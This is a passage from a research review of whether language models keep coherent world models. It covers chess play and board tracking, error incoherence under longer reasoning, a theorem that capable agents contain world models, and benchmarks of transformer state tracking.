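|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | under 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | under 0.2 |
| o3 | 1009 | about 0.5 to 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | usually well under 1 |
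| Grok 4 | 773 | about 0.5 to 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | over 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | over 5 |

Stronger models generally needed fewer retries, but GPT-5.2 followed the rules more reliably than o3 without being a stronger player. Models also needed more retries against stronger opponents, presumably because those games led to more difficult positions.

In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half. The prompt supplied the correct board on every turn, so mistakes could not build up from one move to the next, and the later positions must have been harder in themselves. This differs from blindfold play, in which DeepSeek-R1 gradually lost track of the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that models remember standard openings, and they report that leaving the king in check was a frequent error. The pattern fits the results of Pleiss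 and colleagues, even though these positions came from real games.

The models in *Game Arena* date from February 2026 or earlier. In October 2026, *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, by Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, reported ratings for newer models, tied to the scale of the chess website Lichess. With high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6-Sol 2071, based on 32 games each against chess engines. The median grandmaster on Lichess is rated 2730. These models have since been superseded too, but their ratings show that general-purpose models were already playing much better than earlier ones that made illegal moves in most positions.

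### Losing track of imagined moves

To plan ahead, a player has to keep track of how imagined moves change the board. Supplying the current position doesn't help with this, so planning tests state tracking more severely than choosing a single move does.

In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked six models to explain 325 chess moves, split each explanation into small factual claims, and had GPT-5.4 check the claims with a chess engine and other tools. When the models had no tools of their own, the rate of false claims was 10.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, 22.0% for GPT-5.4 and 36.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The rates were 44.1% and 55.5% for two smaller Qwen3 models, which ran without long reasoning.

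The smaller models often put pieces on the wrong squares or got wrong which pieces were attacking which. The leading models largely avoided such mistakes about the current board. Their errors tended to come later, when GPT-5.4 and Claude described a plausible continuation that stopped making sense after several moves. We would expect this if a model reads the given board accurately but updates it unreliably. The model might instead never update a board at all, and write moves that commonly follow one another. We can't tell which explanation is right from the commentary alone.

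When the models could consult the tools before writing, GPT-5.4's rate of false claims fell to 9.2% and DeepSeek's to 14.4%. Misplaced pieces and illegal moves mostly disappeared, and the remaining errors were mainly misjudgments about whether an idea works. The tools included Stockfish, so some of this improvement came from the engine's chess skill and not just from better tracking of the board.

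The true error rates without tools may be higher than reported. When GPT-5.4 marked a claim as wrong, human players agreed 83% to 94% of the time, but when it marked one as correct, they agreed only 14% to 57% of the time. The human checks covered 50 claims, most of which the researchers had picked from those marked wrong.

In a similar test, Bhaskar and colleagues had models predict a whole line of best play for both sides. They counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the player's expected winning rate by at least 10%. On 1,000 positions from ordinary games, Gemini 3.1 Pro's first move was free of mistakes 89.0% of the time, but its whole line only 63.0% of the time. The figures for GPT-5.6-Sol were 86.8% and 61.5%. If each move in a four-move line had an independent 89% chance of being free of mistakes, the whole line would be free of them 63% of the time, so this drop need not mean that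 the models lost track of the position.

The third model in that comparison, Queen, gives clearer evidence of a decline. Bhaskar and colleagues built Queen themselves. It played a sound first move 97.1% of the time, but only 66.6% of its lines were sound throughout. If every move had the same 97.1% chance of being sound, lines would have to be about 14 moves long for a third of them to contain an unsound move. If Queen's lines were shorter than that, its later moves were sound less often than its first.

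### A written board is not always enough

Queen has about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, but it reached a rating of 2697. It combines a small language model with a strong chess network that plays without writing anything. The language model can use the chess network's activations as it writes. Bhaskar and colleagues first trained the language model to answer questions from these activations about the current board and the board after up to eight more moves.

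They also built a version that gave the small language model a complete and accurate written list of the pieces in place of the chess network. On tactical puzzles, the share of sound first moves fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. This shows that having the state in writing is much less useful to a model that can't work out what follows from it. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of a better board representation, since the chess network also supplies expert-level information about which moves are good.

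Queen's training also shows how written reasoning can eventually change a model's parameters. In each round, Queen wrote explanations for the positions after several candidate moves, and a second language model merged these into one explanation of the original position. The researchers then trained Queen to write the merged version directly, so it learned to produce in one analysis what had required several. Seven rounds raised its rating from 1782 to 2697.

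Queen's explanations were less sound than its play. GPT-5.6-Sol, a far weaker player, scored both models' explanations for using chess concepts correctly and without inventing facts. It gave Queen 2.76 out of 5 and itself 3.61, and may have favored its own explanations. But Bhaskar and colleagues accept the weakness as real and suggest that false descriptions could survive from one round to the next, because the training checked the moves more strictly than the prose.

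### Games with unknown rules

In chess, a model can rely on familiar rules, which determine what it needs to write down, mainly the pieces and their squares, and how each move changes the position. In a new game, it first has to find out which features matter and what its actions do. Even a correctly updated description won't help if it omits a necessary object, such as one that opens a door.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2026, tests whether a model can learn the rules of an unknown game by playing it. Leading models scored below 1% at its release, according to Pleiss and colleagues. This suggests that the chess results depend heavily on what models had already learned about chess. But the score covers only the models available at the time, so it is weak evidence about later ones. It also doesn't show whether a model failed to work out the rules, keep track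 of the state, or recognize the goal.

### Do longer chains of reasoning make errors less consistent?

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to correct itself, but also more chances to go wrong in a different way on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by giving models the same question at least 30 times. They divided the error into a part that recurs across attempts, called bias, and a part that varies from one attempt to the next, called variance:

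error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and close to 1 for a model whose attempts scatter around the right answer.

Error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not whether its answers fit a single world model. Suppose the town model always answers that the depot is north of the school, but always answers "no" when asked whether the school is south of the depot. No map fits both answers, yet its error-incoherence is 0 because it makes the same mistake every time. A second model might have a perfect map but make occasional random errors when using it. Its error-incoherence would be 1, because all its error is variance.

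Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions and programming. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that prompted longer reasoning. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in attempts with more reasoning than usual than in shorter ones, although both were about equally accurate.

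This doesn't mean that letting a model reason for longer makes it erratic. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, the share of variance fell, though by much less than it differed between naturally long and short attempts. An unusually long attempt may mean that the model has run into trouble, for example by losing its place and starting again.

Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can also rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, but error-incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%. Something similar may explain the results for Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the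 hardest questions as noisy.

Combining many attempts reduced the share of variance in these experiments. It should help a model that usually tracks the chessboard correctly and only sometimes loses track of a piece, but it can't help a model that makes the same illegal move on every attempt after one move order and never after another.

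## Arguments that incoherence will fade and arguments that it will persist

Whether further training will remove the errors that repeated attempts can't depends partly on what counts as removing them.

### What "passing" and "persistent" would look like

Take a fixed measure of incoherence, such as the share of route pairs that fail the compression test, and follow it as developers train models on more data with more computation. On that measure, incoherence is passing if the error heads toward zero and persistent if it levels off above zero. One simple curve covers both cases:

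error = e + a/Cᵇ

C is the amount of computation used in training, a and b are positive constants, and e is the floor. Suppose each tenfold increase in C halves the part of the error above the floor. With no floor, an error of 40% falls to 20%, 10% and then 5%. With a floor of 4%, it falls to 22%, 13% and then 8.5%. The two curves stay close over a wide range of C, and comparing only two models can't show which curve the error follows.

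The failures may also become rare in easy cases but persist in harder ones. Suppose a model loses track of the state with probability q at each step and never recovers. Cutting q from 1% to 0.1% reduces its failures on a 50-step test from 39% to 5%, but on a 5,000-step test it still fails 99% of the time. Because apparent progress depends on the test, a forecast has to specify the test, its length, and whether the model may write out its reasoning. The test also has to be one that a perfect model could pass.

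### A proof that capable agents contain world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the most rigorous argument that incoherence will fade. It proves that an agent that does well enough at a wide range of multi-step tasks must have learned how its environment responds to actions.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. P is the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state, and these probabilities never change. A goal is a list of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists, such as "repair the machine or fetch an engineer". The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest list. The agent's policy is a fixed rule that picks an action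 for each goal and history.

Richens and colleagues then assume a level of competence. For every goal of depth n or less,

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

The failure rate δ is 0 for a perfect agent and 1 for an agent that may fail every time. Under these assumptions, the agent's choices are enough to compute an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

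|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.075 of P for goals of depth 101 and within 0.0075 for goals of depth 10,001. If δ is 0.9, the estimate is only sure to be within 0.22 at depth 101, but goals about nine times deeper bring the bound back to 0.075. So even an agent that usually fails must know its environment well, provided that its chance of success on every very long task is at least a tenth of the best possible.

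The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the street north from the bakery is icy, so that going north reaches the chapel 70% of the time and otherwise leaves the walker at the bakery. We don't know this probability and want to learn it from the agent. We give the agent the goal of going north from the bakery ten times and reaching the chapel either at most k times or more than k times. Its first action must show which alternative it is attempting. When k is 6, "more than k" has a 65% chance of success and "at most k" has 35%. When k is 7, "at most k" has 62% and "more than k" has 38%. A perfect agent therefore switches at 7, and we estimate the probability as 7/10. An agent with a failure rate of 20% has to switch at the same point, because the worse bet's chance of success is too far below the better one's. More attempts give a finer estimate, and repeating the procedure for every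 state and action recovers the whole environment.

The result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. If such an agent goes north instead of east to reach the chapel, we learn that north is at least as likely to work as east, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can put useful limits on P from such an agent's policy.

### Do language models meet the conditions?

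The competence condition is the hardest to meet, because δ has to hold for the agent's worst goal and not just on average. In a world without chance, like the ordinary town, P is 0 or 1 and the error bound is zero. An agent that relied on one false street would attempt something impossible for some goal and fail every time, so its δ would be 1, which the premise already excludes. The theorem shows that an agent can't be both incoherent and competent at everything, but not that training will make an agent that competent.

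Richens and colleagues tested what happens when the condition fails. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The model of the environment they recovered from the agents was still fairly accurate on average, and it improved with the depth of the goals the agents could handle, at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst case. High average competence may therefore be enough for an agent to have a fairly accurate world model, although the test environment was very small.

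The goals also need to be varied, but the proof uses only a small set of either-or goals, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough. However, nobody trains language models on such goals, and an agent whose tasks never involve some part of town may know nothing about it. The guarantee is also weak for rare events. If an event's probability P is 0.01, the error bound at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. The guarantee extends to rarer events as agents improve, so the theorem fits the prediction that failures will move to harder cases better than the prediction that they will disappear.

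A third condition is that the agent sees the full state, but a language model reading a list of chess moves never sees the board. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents with partial information and to agents that choose at random. The failure rate must then be below 1/2, because an agent that flipped a coin to choose between the two bets would do at least half as well as possible, and its choices would reveal nothing.

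Cifuentes calls the extended result somewhat counterintuitive. After the first action, moving at random is an optimal way to pursue the goals in the proof, so the agent has to know the odds but never needs to know where it is. It can even achieve a goal without realizing it. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of the true state, it could pursue them perfectly without knowing the underlying world. The theorem might also fail if the agent were penalized for slowness. Because the theorem covers only the agent's map and not its ability to locate itself, it doesn't rule out the failure seen in the taxi model trained on random walks, which had a good map but lost its place when its position signal was weak and overlapping features interfered.

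*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) comes closer to the problem of localization. Its agents aren't told which task or environment they face and observe only their own history, so anything they know about their situation must be in their memory. The paper examines what further conditions would let someone decode the environment's behavior from that memory.

Finally, a world model that researchers can extract from a policy need not be one that the agent uses. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes the model, not that the agent plans with it. A huge table of memorized responses or a collection of heuristics would satisfy the theorem. This is an objection only if coherence means having one unified representation, not if it means that the agent's behavior fits one world. The method can also miss knowledge that a probe would find, if the agent knows its environment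 but plans badly. Another version of the theorem measures success by the agent's own beliefs, so it recovers what the agent believes instead of what is true. But that version assumes that the agent has a single model and acts on it fairly consistently.

### Mistakes that barely affect the training loss

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token, so it barely penalizes a rare confusion between two states, even though that confusion can matter to an agent that has to finish a task. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. Suppose that once in 10,000 tokens, the model mixes up two states and gives the correct token a probability of 1% instead of 50%. This adds log 50, or about 3.9, to the penalty for that token, which averages to 0.0004 per token. Even a perfect model has a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69, at a corner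 where two turns are equally likely, so the confusion raises the loss by less than 0.1%. Yet a run of 1,000 steps has about a 10% chance of containing such a confusion.

The reply is that training still pushes against rare confusions, even if only weakly. A model can reach the lowest possible loss only if it predicts correctly after every history, and as it eliminates the more common errors, rare confusions make up a larger share of the loss it can still remove. A billion tokens would also contain about 100,000 examples of these confusions, which is plenty to learn from if they resemble one another.

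Reinforcement learning on long tasks penalizes rare confusions much more than pretraining does. If a model gets confused about once every 10,000 steps, and a single confusion ruins a 1,000-step task, the model loses its reward in about 10% of attempts. However, the reward doesn't identify which step went wrong, and small chess models stopped improving under reinforcement learning long before they played well. Rare confusions probably fade slowly in pretraining and faster in reinforcement learning on long tasks that expose them, but no one has measured either rate directly.

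### Tracking many events with a fixed number of layers

Another argument that incoherence will persist is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if it used one layer to update the state after each event, it would soon run out of layers.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that a transformer can track a sequence of events with far fewer layers than there are events. Suppose someone swaps cups on a table eight times. The first layer can combine neighboring swaps into four double swaps, the second can combine those into two, and the third can combine those into one rearrangement. About log₂ T layers are enough for T events. Some worlds need only a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. For example, if a button switches a lamp on and off, the model can count all the presses at once and check whether the total is odd.

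No fixed number of layers is enough to track shuffles of five or more objects over sequences of every length, unless two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same. Roughly, TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, and NC¹ contains those that circuits can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Most computer scientists expect the classes to differ, but nobody has proved it, so *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) still has to assume it.

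Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 small worlds, using sequences of 100 events. For every world, the best of 20 training runs was over 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. But on the lamp problem, accuracy dropped when the sequences were longer or the number of presses was unusual, apparently because the models had learned to handle only the totals they had often seen. Accuracy did not drop for a recurrent network, which updates one state after each event, or for transformers trained to write out the intermediate states and give most weight to recent text. Shortcuts are therefore a good reason to expect incoherence when a model answers immediately, but a weaker reason when it can write out intermediate states first.

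In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) challenge the suspicion that transformers only appear to track state. They trained models to report the order of three or five objects after each of 100 shuffles, then examined them with probes and by copying activations between runs. The models learned one of two methods. Some combined neighboring shuffles into larger and larger groups, much as in the cup example. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then used grouping to find the right one. Neither method relies only on surface cues, although the second begins with a heuristic and seems harder to carry out reliably.

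Both methods worked almost perfectly on sequences up to about the length used in training and then failed abruptly, though models that used only grouping generally stayed accurate on somewhat longer sequences. Model size had little effect on which method a model learned. The architecture and starting parameters mattered more, and sometimes the order of the training data determined the method. This is some evidence against relying on size alone, but brief preliminary training could steer models toward either method.

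The abrupt failure also weakens the argument from depth. If each layer doubles the length a model can handle, 12 layers are enough for 4,096 shuffles and 20 layers for over a million. The models failed at around 100 shuffles, so the limit came from what they had learned, not their number of layers. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same methods to follow situations described in ordinary language.

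*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* measures how far such limits extend in practice. In its benchmark, StateBench, a model reads a list of changes to several variables and must give their final values. The researchers trained small models with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 changes and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. They also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the benchmark, without training them on it.

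| | Set once | Overwritten | Incremented | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | x = 4 | x = 4, later x = 2 | x = x + 5 | x and y trade values |
| Small transformers | Fail on much longer sequences | Fail on much longer sequences | Fail on much longer sequences | Don't fully learn even the training lengths |
| Small recurrent models | Perfect | Perfect | Perfect | Perfect at training lengths, worse beyond them |
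| The four leading models | Strong | Strong | Chance level by 10,000 to 64,000 tokens | Chance level by 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |

The overwritten variables are easier because a new value erases any earlier mistake. When a program increments or swaps variables, an early mistake usually remains to the end. The four-corner town is an easy case of overwriting, because the latest north or south turn shows which side of town the walker is on. Real programs include both kinds of update. In a standard collection of short Python functions, the results of many samples depended on almost every step, while the results of many others depended on very few.

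The four leading models could write out their reasoning, so written steps have not removed the limit, at least at these lengths. Recording every change in a sequence of 64,000 would also take an enormous amount of writing. A model could instead run a short program and get every answer right, but then the program, not the model, would be tracking the state. Since the models do well on short sequences and fail on long ones, failures seem to be moving to harder cases, but one round of tests can't show how quickly this is happening.

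The success of recurrent models suggests that developers could reduce the problem by changing the architecture, but that alone doesn't seem to be enough. A 7-billion-parameter model that combined transformer and recurrent layers, trained on ordinary text, was still at chance on the swaps at every length. Wording also mattered. Small pretrained models were nearly perfect on variables set once in a familiar test format, but close to chance when the same changes appeared as edits to a spreadsheet. This is incoherent, because both formats describe the same state.

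### Situations that training never covers

No training set can contain every chess game or every route through Manhattan, so a model will always encounter histories it hasn't seen. The usual reply is that it doesn't need to see them all if it can recognize when different histories lead to the same state. But this assumes that models have that ability, which is the point in dispute. How well the taxi and Othello models could do this depended heavily on their training data.

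A stronger form of the argument is that the world changes, so the data for some situations doesn't exist yet. Richens and colleagues accept something like this, concluding that an agent can be reliably general only where it can feasibly learn how the environment works, and that elsewhere it will have to keep learning as it acts. But a model that has no data about a new street can still be coherent. It becomes incoherent if it learns about the street in one context and fails to use that knowledge in another, as Park's model did with some of its invented Atlantic cities. More data about the past wouldn't fix that, but better ways of integrating new facts might.

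### What prominent skeptics and optimists say

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025), argued that language models don't form reliable world models. "Stability, even in the light of imperfection, is key", he wrote, which is close to asking for coherence rather than completeness or perfect accuracy. He added that chess should be an easy case because its rules never change, "yet even there LLMs are easily led astray". His example is now weaker for ordinary games, since general-purpose models were playing at ratings above 2000 by October 2026, but long sequences of swaps still produce the kind of instability he describes.

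In December 2025, Marcus told Marketplace (2025) that world models are key to artificial general intelligence. In his most recent statement, *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published in November 2026, Marcus (2026) granted that "there is an argument that things are improving", but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. He could be right about that even if incoherence is temporary.

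Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes systems that do very well on some problems and fail on similar ones in *Jagged Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2026). She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." She is also wary of the term "world model". In a Chinese-language feature by 蒋 (2026), *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, she says the term has come to mean whatever current AI lacks, and that nobody knows what such a model would have to include or whether it would produce general intelligence. She also says there that language models often make mistakes about maps and physical situations. The feature then cites the 2024 taxi study and attributes the model's failures to its lack of a mental map. Later work by Beckmann and colleagues contradicts that explanation for the model trained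 on random walks, but not for the ones trained on shortest paths.

Mitchell also doubts the tests themselves, arguing in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. If she is right, falling error on one benchmark is weak evidence for either side.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, goes further. In April 2026, he said that language models are not the future of AI and that "they fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). At a robotics conference in November, he was still urging researchers not to focus on language models, according to the headline of 网易's *LeCun：AI 研究者应放弃四条技术路线，别把重点放在 LLM 上* (2026). He wants systems that learn to predict the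 consequences of actions by observing the world.

On the optimistic side, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that it does and that the evidence is clear. This conflicts with the skeptics less directly than it seems to, because people have incoherent beliefs too, so a system could match human intelligence and still contradict itself.

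Richens and colleagues agree with LeCun that a capable agent needs a world model. They take their theorem as a reason to build agents with explicit world models, and cite LeCun's proposal as an example. The theorem also implies that if language models become competent at a wide enough range of long tasks, they will have learned a world model whether or not anyone designed it in. LeCun doubts that language models will become that competent, and the theorem doesn't show whether they will.
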